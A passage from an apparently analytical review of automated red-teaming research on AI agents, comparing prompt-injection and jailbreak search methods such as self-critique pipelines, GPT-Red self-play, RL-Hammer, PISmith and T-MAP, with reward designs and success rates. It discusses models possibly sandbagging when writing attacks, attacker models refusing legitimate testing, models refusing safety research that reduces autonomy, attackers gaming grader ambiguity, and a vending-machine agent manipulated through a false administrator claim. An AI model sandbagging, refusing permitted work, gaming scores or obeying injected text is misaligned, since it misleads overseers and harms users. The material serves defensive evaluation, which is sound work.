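1. The pipeline resets the simulated environment and runs the current attack against the target.
2. A judge checks whether the attack succeeded. If it did, the search stops.
3. If it failed, a critic identifies the decision at which it failed, the instruction, constraint or observation that blocked it, and what the next attempt should change.
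4. A proposer uses the criticism to write the next attack.

The critic can be external (a separate model session that sees only the record the pipeline passes on), or it can be the target's own session, kept open after the failed run. Suppose the email assistant receives an injection and writes an ordinary summary. It may have never opened the malicious email, recognised the injection and ignored it, or tried to obey and hit a tool error. The summary looks the same in all three cases, but each calls for a different revision to the attack. The target's session still contains the tool results and any reasoning the model wrote, so it provides better evidence of which one happened.

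Kang and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the baseline, separate sessions write the criticism and the next attack. In the second, the target's session writes the criticism and passes only the criticism to an external attacker. In the third, the target's session does both jobs. Within each comparison, the same model serves as target, critic and attacker, so the differences should come from which session does each job rather than from one model being more capable than another.

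### DTAP-Bench and its judge

The tasks come from DTAP-Bench, the benchmark that *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* introduced. The benchmark has 1,878 direct-misuse tasks and 1,998 indirect-injection tasks in 14 domains, set in working copies of services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. Kang and colleagues used four domains: telecom, office workflows, customer relationship management (CRM) and code.

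Every task has its own judge, a program that inspects the state of the environment after the run. In one CRM task, the attacker wants the agent to send $2,500 through PayPal. The judge records success only if a completed payout of that amount went to the attacker's account, so a promise to pay or a pending payment does not count.

The benchmark's designers built its attacks with their own red-teaming agent, DTAP-Red. For each task, DTAP-Red had up to ten rounds to defeat a stand-in target, GPT-5.1 running in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The designers kept the attacks that succeeded, so every red-teaming task in the benchmark should have a working attack against that agent, which is the same one Kang and colleagues tested.

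### A better critic and a worse attacker

The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the search found a successful attack. OpenClaw and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) are two other frameworks for running agents.

| Target and threat | External critic and attacker | Target as critic, external attacker | Target as critic and attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.3 | 63.2 | 46.2 |
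| All direct misuse | 73.1 | 76.0 | 53.7 |
| All indirect injection | 49.4 | 56.8 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5.1, Agents SDK, direct | 75.7 | 85.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5.1, Agents SDK, indirect | 55.5 | 66.1 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw, direct | 80.5 | 86.2 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw, indirect | 56.8 | 61.4 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK, direct | 42.5 | 43.5 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK, indirect | 26.8 | 43.0 | 41.3 |

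Moving criticism into the target's session raised the overall success rate by 5.9 points. The gain was larger for indirect injections (7.4 points) than for direct misuse (2.9), which fits the explanation that an injection can fail for reasons a critic outside the session can't easily see. Letting the target also write the next attack lowered the overall success rate by 17.0 points, with a larger drop for direct misuse (22.3) than for injections (14.0).

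The totals don't quite match the rows below them. They show a gain of 2.9 points from the target's criticism for direct misuse, but if the three agents had the same weights in both columns, the baseline of 73.1% would imply a gain of at least 4.8 points. The baseline total may include a different mix of runs. A simple average over the three agents gives larger gains, 5.5 points for direct misuse and 10.5 for injections, so the headline figure may understate the benefit.

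### What the target's session knows

To find out what makes the target's criticism useful, Kang and colleagues removed the model's reasoning from the session but kept the rest of the history. An external attacker still wrote the next attack. With GPT-5.1 in the Agents SDK, the attack success rate fell from 82% to 67% on injections and from 71% to 65% on direct misuse. With Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, it fell from 31% to 17% on injections and from 42% to 25% on direct misuse.

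These losses are about as large as the whole advantage of self-criticism. On GPT-5.1 in the Agents SDK, replacing the external critic with the target raised the success rate by 10.6 points on injections and 9.8 on direct misuse, while removing the target's reasoning lowered it by 15 and 6. The comparison is only approximate, because the two experiments' success rates with full context don't match, so they evidently used different tasks. But it suggests that a target without its reasoning may be little better than an outside critic.

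If so, an external critic that received the full record, including the reasoning, might do just as well as the target. Kang and colleagues didn't run that experiment, which would separate the value of the information from the value of staying in the same session.

Either arrangement is better suited to a developer testing its own agent than to modeling a real adversary. Someone who plants an injection in an email normally can't ask the recipient's agent why it ignored the message or read its reasoning. The search still produces ordinary injections, but an adversary without this help would probably need more attempts to find them.

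### Refusals explain only part of the loss

When the target wrote its own next attack, the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%, and the share of steps with a refusal rose from 10.1% to 33.0%. A safety-trained model that has just worked out how an attack could have succeeded may recognise the next request as harmful and decline it.

Nearly all of that rise came from GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw, which went from almost no refusals to refusing on 84.0% of tasks. Gemini refused on 71% to 80% of tasks in all three arrangements. GPT-5.1 in the Agents SDK refused on only 3.6% of tasks when it wrote its own attacks, but its success rate still fell by 24.9 points on direct misuse and 22.0 on injections. In OpenClaw, the same model's success rate fell by 29.5 and 18.7 points. The success rates of the two GPT-5.1 agents therefore fell by about the same amount, although the OpenClaw agent refused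 more than twenty times as often.

A refusal also didn't necessarily end the search. OpenClaw's success rate was at least 42.7% in both threat models, so if the refusal and success rates are measured over the same tasks, more than a quarter of tasks had both, perhaps because a later attempt worked. Kang and colleagues don't define what they counted as a refusal, and some refusals could be the target rejecting an attack, as a robust agent should.

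They suggest sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, as an explanation for the loss without refusals. The model might return something that looks like an attack but leaves out the change its own criticism recommended. They say only that the results are "consistent with" sandbagging, because they can't tell from a weak proposal why it is weak.

The target's weak attacks may have more ordinary explanations than sandbagging. The external attacker keeps a history of earlier candidates and results, and its instructions can be written for attack search. The target's session was set up to do a user's task, and it may have seen only the latest attempt. A fair test would give a fresh session of the same model the same criticism and the same information the target had, with no attack history or specialised instructions. If the fresh session also wrote weak attacks, sandbagging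 would not be needed to explain the target's.

A model can also write bad attacks because it lacks practice. *Learning to Attack and Defend* gives an example in which an untrained Qwen2.5-14B did not refuse, but surrounded a jailbreak with commentary that revealed its purpose, then only reworded the harmful request. Training can improve such attackers. The trained attackers in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) outperformed an untrained Qwen3-8B.

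*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for sabotage and found refusals but no clear sabotage. Four models, including GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, acted as research assistants in an AI company, with opportunities to do safety research badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus preview often refused, especially when the research would reduce a model's autonomy. A language model grader flagged some runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm. The tasks didn't involve writing attacks, and a model might sabotage only when it expects not to be caught. Still, the false alarms are a reason to be cautious about inferring intent from poor work.

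### A robust target or an unwilling attacker

Whatever the cause, weak proposals can make an agent look safer than it is. In the last column of the table, GPT-5.1 in the Agents SDK resisted nearly 40% of direct misuse, but it resisted only 14.5% when an external attacker used the same source of criticism.

Even 14.5% probably overstates the agent's resistance. DTAP-Red had already beaten this agent on the benchmark's tasks, so most of the remaining failures should be cases where the search missed a working attack. The same applies to the 33.9% of injection tasks on which the best arrangement failed. This inference is weaker if Kang and colleagues changed the agent's setup, or if some of DTAP-Red's attacks had worked once by luck. For this target at least, generating attacks still looks like the main limit.

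Gemini's results suggest the same thing. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* tried its stored attacks on Gemini 3 Pro in Google's ADK, without adapting them to the new target. The injections succeeded on 54.7% of telecom tasks, 65.9% of workflow tasks, 69.9% of CRM tasks and 77.9% of code tasks. In Kang and colleagues' baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the attacks against itself and could revise them after each failure, but the success rate across those four domains was 26.8%. A search that adapts to its target would normally succeed more often than attacks written for a different one, and Gemini's high refusal rate suggests that it was reluctant to write attacks, although Google may have made the newer model more robust.

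Hofer and colleagues changed the attacker while keeping the target fixed. Universal injections against Qwen3-4B succeeded 10.7% of the time when GPT-5-mini wrote them and 45.2% when GPT-5 did. With GPT-5 as the target, the same change raised the rate from 0.4% to 4.7%. The attacker mattered much less for attacks written for one known task, which succeeded against Qwen3-4B 36.6% of the time with GPT-5-mini and 44.6% with GPT-5. An evaluator who had only GPT-5-mini could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that universal injections hardly work.

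Part of that gap comes from ability, since a universal injection is harder to write. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on jailbreaks and found that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. A team that keeps an old attacker while its agent improves could therefore measure a rise in robustness that comes partly from the attacker falling behind. Using the target's own model as the attacker avoids this capability mismatch, but a model trained to refuse more often may also become a worse attacker. The measured success rate would then fall both because the target refuses more and because the attacker is weaker.

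Refusals can be hard to count because they take several forms. Hofer and colleagues found empty injections, injections that warned the target, and injections that followed the required output format but contained a polite refusal instead of an attack. They then told the attacker that it was doing a defensive security assessment in a sandbox, and gave low marks to injections that the target refused. These changes nearly eliminated empty injections and cut the total share of unusable results from about 47% to 23%, but well-formatted refusals rose from 10% to 21% of the outcomes examined. Checking only the format would have missed those refusals and made the problem look almost completely fixed.

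Commercial testers have run into the same problem. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda of Dreadnode told Help Net Security that the firm's red-teaming agent sometimes refused to assemble legitimate tests because its underlying model treated the operator's goal as harmful. For its tests of Llama Scout, the firm used Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 as both attacker and judge. Changing models is a sensible remedy, but coverage will still be uneven if the replacement refuses some subjects too.

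An evaluator can catch much of this by reading a sample of the proposed attacks and reporting how many were usable. If a third of the attempts contain no attack, ten runs test fewer than seven attacks. Another easy check is to try a few attacks already known to work on similar agents.

### The missing fourth version

Kang and colleagues tested three of the four possible pairings of critic and attacker, leaving out an external critic with the target as attacker. Without that pairing, we can't tell whether the target writes poor attacks in general or mainly after analysing its own failure. If the effects of critic and attacker were additive, the missing pairing would succeed on about 40% of tasks (57.3 minus 17.0). A much higher success rate would suggest that writing the critique makes the target's next attack worse.

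A follow-up on GPT-5.5 makes the second half of the paper's title look less general. It used a selected subset of the tasks.

| GPT-5.5 agent and threat | External critic and attacker | Target as critic, external attacker | Target as critic and attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents SDK, direct | 56.0 | 63.0 | 59.3 |
| OpenClaw, direct | 57.4 | 64.7 | 62.3 |
| Agents SDK, indirect | 37.8 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
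| OpenClaw, indirect | 41.3 | 52.6 | 42.0 |

Kang and colleagues write that the same ordering holds, but only the top-ranked configuration stays the same. Having the target both diagnose failures and write attacks beat the baseline in three of the four settings, but was clearly worse overall in the main experiment. On direct misuse, having the target write its own attacks lowered results by only 2.4 to 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, compared with 25 to 30 for GPT-5.1. The advantage of self-critique was steadier, at 5.0 to 11.3 points. The evidence that the target is a useful critic is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is a weak attacker, and its weakness as an attacker may depend heavily on the model.

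### What the appendix leaves open

The appendix doesn't give the number of attempts per search or the number of tasks in each group, though it lists both among the details a final version should include. It also doesn't specify whether the results come from one run or several. Because the 63.2% figure measures coverage, it is hard to compare with other studies' figures without the number of attempts.

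The detailed results also contain errors. The workflow table repeats the telecom table's figures, so it can't be used to confirm the study's largest gain, a rise from 44.4% to 66.7% on direct workflow attacks. The table labelled CRM may be the missing workflow table, because it uses the nine risk categories that DTAP-Bench defines for workflow tasks. But when every category and agent in its direct-misuse half is weighted equally, the average success rate falls slightly with self-criticism, from 54% to 53%. That matches neither the 22.3-point gain the paper reports for workflow nor the 8.5-point gain it reports for CRM.

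Some of the most striking individual gains also rest on very little data. GPT-5.1 in the Agents SDK went from 0% to 100% on direct code injection, but all the figures in that row are either 0 or 100, as they would be if the row covered a single task.

### Feedback is not yet selection

In all three arrangements, each round produces and runs one new candidate attack, so there is never a pool to choose from. Better criticism helps by improving the next attack, which makes this a swap test within the generation stage. The roles of critic and attacker also overlap a little, because the critic has to recommend a change as well as explain the failure.

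The target's diagnosis could nevertheless help with selection. In a search that keeps several failed attacks and refines only a few, the target could report in each session how close it came to obeying, and the selector could rank the failures by those reports. The target would have evidence that GPT-4o-mini lacked when it compared the wording of attacks for AutoInject. But its reports might be wrong, since a model's account of its own behaviour may not match the actual cause. An evaluator could test the reports in the same way as TrajRed's progress scores, by refining both high-rated and low-rated failures and comparing how often each group succeeds.

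## GPT-Red and other trained attackers: improving the generator

Kang and colleagues didn't train any of their models, but other researchers train the attacker. The largest published example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026 and keeps for internal use. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, to attack other models, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model.

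### A defender to practise on

GPT-Red works in a terminal and has a tool that runs the target agent, which Wallace and colleagues call the defender. It saves a draft attack in a file and sends the file to the tool, which places the draft where a real adversary could have put it, such as in a search result, and runs the defender. The tool then returns a record of what the defender did, feedback from judge models and, in some settings, the probabilities of the defender's tokens. GPT-Red can edit the file and try again.

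In some settings, GPT-Red can also write programs that test many drafts at once. In one published example, the defender had to name the first European car brand in a message, and the attacker's task was to make it name the second. A script ran five wordings five times each. Four worked every time and the fifth worked once. The attacker submitted one of the four. In another example, GPT-Red found a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly splitting the possibilities into groups.

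### The self-play loop

In self-play, the attacker and its defenders train against each other. Each round has seven steps:

1. The system picks a task, its starting files and one defender.
2. It picks a place where the attacker may write, usually one tool result, and a goal, such as sending an API key to an outside server.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits one final attack. The system discards the practice runs.
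4. Programs and language models check that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The system inserts the final attack into the defender's task, and the defender continues from that point.
6. The system scores the attacker on whether it reached its goal, and the defender on whether it resisted and still finished the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender must also finish the user's task, so it can't get the maximum score by refusing everything. Most of the tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training, with one tool result or file that the attacker can change.

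The validity checks in step 4 stop the attacker from winning in ways that a real adversary couldn't. For instance, the attacker is allowed to change the text of one web page, but not the search tool that returns the page. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or require it to match the tool's usual format. When the attacker replaces an image, the new image must still contain the facts the user needs.

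Attackers still found gaps in the scoring. In one case, the defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe exploiting such ambiguity as a common trick.

### Where GPT-Red selects

GPT-Red has no separate selector. The attacker decides which draft to refine, when to stop and which version to submit. Only the submitted version counts toward the reward, and it has to work again in a fresh run. An attacker that submits a draft after one lucky success will often get no reward, so training favours testing drafts repeatedly, as in the car-brand example.

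Reinforcement learning updates the model on the whole search, so training can improve both how it writes attacks and how it chooses which one to submit. This makes it hard to divide GPT-Red's gains between generation and selection. One way to separate them would be to compare the number of searches in which any practice run succeeded with the number in which the submitted attack succeeded. The difference would show how often GPT-Red had a working draft but submitted something else, or submitted a draft that worked only sometimes. Wallace and colleagues don't report this comparison.

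### Why a varied set of defenders helped

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. Wallace and colleagues reduced this mode collapse by training against many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack. An attack that beats one defender may fail against another, so the attacker does better if it first probes the defender for weaknesses.

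In one test, an attacker was trained against nine fixed defenders. Many of the attacks found for one defender did not transfer to the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender. The result doesn't show how varied the attacks on any single defender were, since the attacker could have learned just one trick for each.

Updating the defender during training also improved the attacker. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and was more likely to repeat itself. In self-play, the defender learns to resist each new trick, so the attacker's success rate falls until it finds another. Later attackers were also generally better at beating earlier defenders, so they had not simply forgotten old tricks while learning new ones.

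### The same number of queries, used in sequence

Wallace and colleagues tested whether the practice tool does more than allow extra attempts by comparing two ways of using the same number of defender queries. In best-of-N sampling, the attacker writes N attacks independently. In sequential refinement, it sees the result of each attempt before writing the next. The same untrained model wrote the attacks in both cases, for tasks in which a user message tries to override the developer's instructions.

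Sequential refinement succeeded on more tasks for the same number of queries, and its lead grew as the number of queries rose. A task counted as a success if any attempt worked. Neither method had to choose a final attack, so the improvement came from better candidates. But the sequential attacker probably used more tokens per query, because it had to read the earlier results.

Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *SIRAJ*, with three attempts per case and DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, as the attacker. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded, counting only those where the target had refused the original, undisguised request.

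| Target | Independent attempts | Attacker sees its earlier attacks | Attacker also sees what the target did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 34.2 | 37.8 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5 | 45.7 | 47.3 | 52.2 |
| o4-mini | 37.6 | 49.6 | 55.8 |

Showing the attacker the target's actions added 5 to 8 points on all three models. Showing it only the earlier attacks, with a note that they had failed, added 12 points on o4-mini but less than 4 on the other two. The record of a failed run therefore seems useful to the attacker even when the judge's verdict is only yes or no.

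### What training added to GPT-5.5

Wallace and colleagues then compared people, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red on scenarios from a public injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the defender, it did about as well as the human competitors. It did much better with the practice tool, and GPT-Red, which also had the tool, did better still. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human competitors in 13%.

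The first improvement came from giving the same model feedback and more attempts. Both models had the tool in the second comparison, so that improvement came from training. GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 after the same number of tool calls, so training had improved either its attacks or its use of feedback. But GPT-Red also tended to call the tool more often, so extra queries probably explain some of its overall lead. The number of queries may also differ at equal tool calls if a script could run the defender many times in a single call, as in the car-brand example.

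The comparison with people is less controlled. It does not equalize the number of attempts, and GPT-Red may receive more information about a failed run than a human competitor would. Wallace and colleagues also point out that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

A test with a different budget gave attackers ten data-theft tasks against OpenAI's Codex coding agent running GPT-5.4 mini. Each attacker could move between tasks as it chose and apply what it had learned. Wallace and colleagues ran each attacker three times and recorded the number of successful injections relative to the total tokens it had used.

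GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easier tasks but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red continued to succeed. If GPT-5.5 had only needed more time, it would have kept improving as it used more tokens, so it was more likely limited by its ability to write a working attack or learn from failures. There were only ten tasks, though, so a few difficult ones could account for most of the difference. The attackers also chose the order of the tasks, so GPT-Red may have divided its effort better as well as written better attacks.

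OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that managed a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red tested messages on a simulation of the agent, then used what worked on the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The successful message falsely identified the sender as a trusted administrator. Practising on a close copy let GPT-Red discard failed drafts before the real system's owner saw any of them.

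### When the attacker's output trains the target

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which made it harder for GPT-Red to beat. When Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red against successive models in their copy of the competition, its success rate fell with each release, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

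The drop from 84% to below 4% looks larger than it should because the two figures appear to measure different things. The first is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a working attack, and the second is the average success rate across attempts. If each attempt had a 4% chance of working, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once in about a third of scenarios.

Selecting the strongest attacks also changes the result. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each succeeded over several trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on tasks from datasets left out of training and on coding tasks, a domain left out entirely. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, well below the near-perfect score on direct injections. Some errors in the labels and scoring may have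 lowered these results.

A low success rate for GPT-Red shows that GPT-5.6 has learned to resist this attacker, but a different attacker might still find other weaknesses. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in the human competition's dataset, counting one result that a manual check corrected. This is useful evidence from another source, but the competitors wrote those attacks for earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

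The fall in success rate also makes the next attacker harder to train. At a success rate of 0.05%, only about 0.4% of groups of eight attacks would contain a success, too few for the attacker to learn much from. Wallace and colleagues hope instead that attackers will learn more as the models they train against become more robust.

### RL-Hammer: learning from an easy target

RL-Hammer, which performed poorly in the TrajRed comparison, addresses this shortage of successes by attacking two targets at once. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite an attacker's goal as an injection, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the group-comparison training described earlier.

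Plain GRPO reached about 60% against an undefended Llama model but stayed near zero against well-defended ones. Training first on the easy model didn't help either, because the attacker learned tricks that worked only there. Wen and colleagues instead ran every candidate against both an easy and a robust target. The reward was:

- 1 if the attack worked on both
- α if it worked only on the robust target
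- 1 − α if it worked only on the easy target
- 0 if it worked on neither

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1. Early in training, the attacker can learn from its successes on the easy target. Some of those attacks also work on the robust target and earn a higher reward, so the attacker learns to favour them.

Wen and colleagues also removed GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the original model, since the attacker didn't need to remain good at anything else. On InjecAgent, an attacker trained only on the easy model never succeeded against GPT-4o, while one trained on both succeeded in 98% of cases. The best attacker had a 72% success rate against GPT-5.

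These skills often did not transfer. An attacker trained on GPT-5-mini succeeded in 92% of cases against that model but in none against GPT-5. The attackers also tended to settle on a fixed introduction and ending that they wrapped around any goal. Wen and colleagues note that one could then reuse the wrapper without the trained attacker. When the researchers added rewards for variety, the attackers often earned them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

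Training RL-Hammer takes many queries. It generates 99,200 candidates (310 goals, eight candidates per goal, 40 passes through the data) and runs each one against both targets. *Heads of Security* (2026) reused the recipe and trained on the same number of candidates, in 1,240 steps of 80.

### PISmith: learning more from rare successes

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, used only the defended target and changed how the attacker learns. They identified two problems with GRPO when successes are rare: the attacker copies its first few successes and stops exploring, and the many failures outweigh what it could learn from the successes.

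PISmith deals with the first problem by rewarding randomness in the attacker's choice of words when that randomness falls too low. The bonus is largest when few attacks work and shrinks as the success rate rises. For the second problem, PISmith gives rare successes more weight. GRPO scores each candidate by its advantage,

A = (r − m) / σ

where r is the candidate's reward (1 or 0), m is the average reward in its group and σ is the standard deviation. When m is below 0.5, PISmith multiplies the advantage of each success by

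γ = 1 + 4 × (0.5 − m) / 0.5

Suppose one candidate in a group of 15 succeeds. Its advantage is about 3.7 and each failure's is about −0.27, so the 14 failures together exactly balance the success. PISmith multiplies that 3.7 by about 4.5, so the success far outweighs the failures combined.

Yin and colleagues tested PISmith against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injections, on 13 benchmarks in which a model answers questions or works with documents. Standard GRPO succeeded on 5% of single attempts and PISmith on 87%. PISmith's success rate fell to 9% without the bonus for randomness and to 57% without the extra weight for successes. Both methods used the same starting model and the same number of target queries, so the improvement came from better learning.

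The results also include both baselines for judging selection: the average single-attempt rate (random choice) and coverage at ten (the oracle).

| Test | Attacker | Random choice | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B, 13 benchmarks | Standard GRPO | 5% | 13% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B, 13 benchmarks | RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B, 13 benchmarks | PISmith | 87% | 100% |
| GPT-5-nano, AgentDojo | PISmith | 24% | 38% |
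| GPT-5-nano, AgentDojo | PISmith with wider training | 52% | 75% |

On the 13 benchmarks, a random PISmith attack did better than an oracle's pick from ten RL-Hammer attacks. No selector could have closed that gap, so generation was the bottleneck. The same happened on AgentDojo when Yin and colleagues added training tasks from another benchmark, AgentDyn. Random choice from the new pool succeeded on 52% of cases, compared with 38% for the oracle on the old pool. Better generation also increased the possible gain from selection, as the gap between random choice and the oracle grew from 14 to 23 percentage points.

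The AgentDojo figures may be somewhat high because the full benchmark used for testing includes workspace tasks the attacker trained on. The wider training set probably required more queries. In the comparison with PISmith, RL-Hammer was trained on only 15,000 candidates, less than a sixth of the number in its original recipe. PISmith learned more from that small budget, but RL-Hammer might have caught up with a larger one.

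### Training queries and test queries

PISmith also used fewer target queries than the search methods over the 1,700 test cases. It used 15,000 queries in training and ten more per test case, for a total of 32,000. TAP needed no training but averaged 48.3 queries per case, for a total of 82,110, and PAIR averaged 43.8, for a total of 74,460. With fewer than about 400 cases, TAP would have used fewer queries than PISmith.

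TAP and PAIR succeeded in 11% and 16% of cases, so PISmith's higher success rate did not come from querying the target more. All three methods used the same small model, Qwen3-4B, to write attacks, and a stronger model might have helped TAP and PAIR considerably.

### SIRAJ: more varied scenarios and a smaller attacker

SIRAJ improves scenario generation first, then attack generation. For each agent and type of risk, it lists six harmful outcomes and writes five scenarios for each outcome. It shows the scenario writer the earlier scenarios for the same outcome and asks for a different one.

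A set of 30 scenarios written this way involved an average of 28.4 different sequences of tool calls. The average was 18.3 when the model listed outcomes but wrote the scenarios independently, and 15.6 when it wrote them independently without listing outcomes. Agent-SafetyBench, an existing benchmark, averaged 5.8, but it had far fewer scenarios. When Zhou and colleagues reduced their set to the same size, it averaged 6.6, so most of the advantage over that benchmark came from writing more scenarios.

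To improve the attacks, they trained Qwen3-8B to imitate successful attacks by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters. A prompt divided R1's reasoning into four parts: understanding the scenario, explaining earlier failures, choosing strategies and planning how to apply them. Qwen3-8B learned from summaries of this reasoning, and they then used reinforcement learning to train it further against GPT-5-mini.

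Averaged over five target settings, with three attempts per case, the untrained Qwen3-8B broke 25% of the cases that the target had initially refused, and the trained version broke 51%. R1, its teacher, broke 45% with an ordinary prompt and 51% with a structured one. The trained model matched R1, and its apparent lead came from comparing it with R1 on the ordinary prompt. It also wrote about a third as many tokens as R1. R1 did better on agents whose tools the small model had never seen in training.

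All these attackers had the same number of attempts, so training produced better candidates. Zhou and colleagues measured the gain in scenarios by variety, so it is harder to compare. A more varied set of scenarios could uncover more weaknesses even if the attacker's success rate stayed the same.

### PIMiner: an untrained agent with a memory

PIMiner, which builds its own strategy library, reaches similar results without changing the attacker's weights. It also keeps a summary of what has worked on the current target and benchmark, along with the full history of the current case. Wang and colleagues built the library from 160 pairs of training case and target, with at most ten attempts per pair, for a maximum of 1,600 target runs. They estimate that those runs cost about $20, excluding the cost of the attacker, Claude Opus 4.7.

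On InjecAgent, with GPT-5-nano as the target, the paper reports success rates of 0.01 for PAIR, 0.08 for TAP, 0.96 for RL-Hammer and 1.0 for both PISmith and PIMiner. The last three figures are ASR@10, or coverage at ten, while those for PAIR and TAP are ASR@1, a single-attempt rate. Wang and colleagues copied all the scores except their own from the PISmith paper, where PAIR and TAP used Qwen3-4B to write attacks. The table compares a small attacker model with a frontier one, and one attempt with ten, so it can't show how much the memory contributed.

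On AgentDojo, PIMiner beat PISmith on GPT-5-nano, 53% to 38%, but it had used that model to build its library, and PISmith later reached 75% with wider training. PISmith beat PIMiner on two models that PIMiner had not used before, 78% to 73% on GPT-4o-mini and 81% to 63% on GPT-4.1-nano. PIMiner's results come from 30 cases, so the five-point difference on GPT-4o-mini amounts to fewer than two cases.

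Tests that kept the attacker the same give better evidence that the memory helps. On held-out scenarios from IPIArena, a benchmark based on the public competition, the library and summary together raised coverage at ten by about 20 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and 18 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wang and colleagues also gave the library to PAIR. With Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks against GPT-4o-mini, PAIR's successes rose from 3 to 11 of the 21 test cases (14% to 52%). The maximum number of attempts stayed at ten, so the memory improved the candidates. Selection also contributed, because a router chose the three strategies the attacker saw, but this happened before the attacker wrote anything.

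The memory tests excluded Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust target. Even with its full memory, PIMiner succeeded against it in only one of 21 IPIArena cases and one of 30 AgentDojo cases, too few successes to show whether the memory helped.

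## Evolutionary search: T-MAP, OpenART and AutoRISE

Like PIMiner, evolutionary search selects before it generates, and it does so in every round. It picks parents from a collection of earlier attacks, has a model rewrite them, tests the results and selects which ones to store as possible parents for later rounds.

### T-MAP: borrowing from attacks that worked

*T-MAP* (March 2026) adapts Rainbow Teaming's archive to the direct misuse of tool-using agents. The archive is a grid that crosses eight risk categories, such as data leakage, with eight attack styles, such as role-play. Each of the 64 cells holds the best attack found so far and a record of what the agent did in response.

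The search works as follows:

1. The attacker writes a prompt for every cell, and the pipeline runs them all. A judge rates each run as refused, failed with a tool error, partly successful or fully successful.
2. The search picks a parent from the cells with highly rated attacks, and picks a destination cell at random.
3. An analyst model reads both cells' records and explains why the parent worked and what went wrong in the destination.
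4. The attacker writes a new prompt for the destination. It uses the analysis and a tool-call graph, which counts how often each tool call has succeeded or failed after each other one, with reasons.
5. The pipeline runs the new prompt, which replaces the stored one if the judge rates it higher. If the ratings tie, the judge compares the two records directly.
6. The new run's tool calls go into the graph, where they can inform attacks for any cell.

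The four ratings are a coarse form of the progress score in TrajRed, so a failed attack can still improve a cell.

The main test used GPT-5-mini as the target agent, with five sets of tools: code execution, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. The iterative methods each generated 300 prompts per tool set. The table shows the percentage of the 64 cells whose best prompt ended in a refusal or a full success.

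| Method | What the attacker starts from | Refused | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | Category, style and tool list | 87.8 | 1.9 |
| Repeated sampling | The same, with more attempts | 63.1 | 10.0 |
| Iterative refinement | The cell's own attack and its record | 50.3 | 15.6 |
| Standard evolution | A strong attack from another cell | 23.1 | 32.5 |
| T-MAP | Both cells' records and the tool-call graph | 12.5 | 57.8 |

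Keeping the best of several independent attempts helped only a little. Standard evolution, which starts from an attack that had worked in another cell, helped much more, even though it didn't analyse the agent's tool calls. T-MAP's lead over standard evolution was largest with Slack, Gmail and the browser (34 to 36 percentage points) and smallest with code execution (8 points). With the browser, standard evolution got past refusal in about 59% of cells but fully succeeded in only 3%, so most of its attacks there failed while the agent was using the tools.

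The ablations also point to tool use. Without the tool-call graph, full successes fell from 58.4% to 45.7%, and runs that ended in tool errors rose from 11.0% to 20.1%. Without the analyst's diagnosis, full successes fell to 49.8% and refusals rose from 11.9% to 15.6%. In both cases, the attacker has less information when it writes. No version kept the diagnosis and the graph but picked parents at random, which would have tested parent selection more directly.

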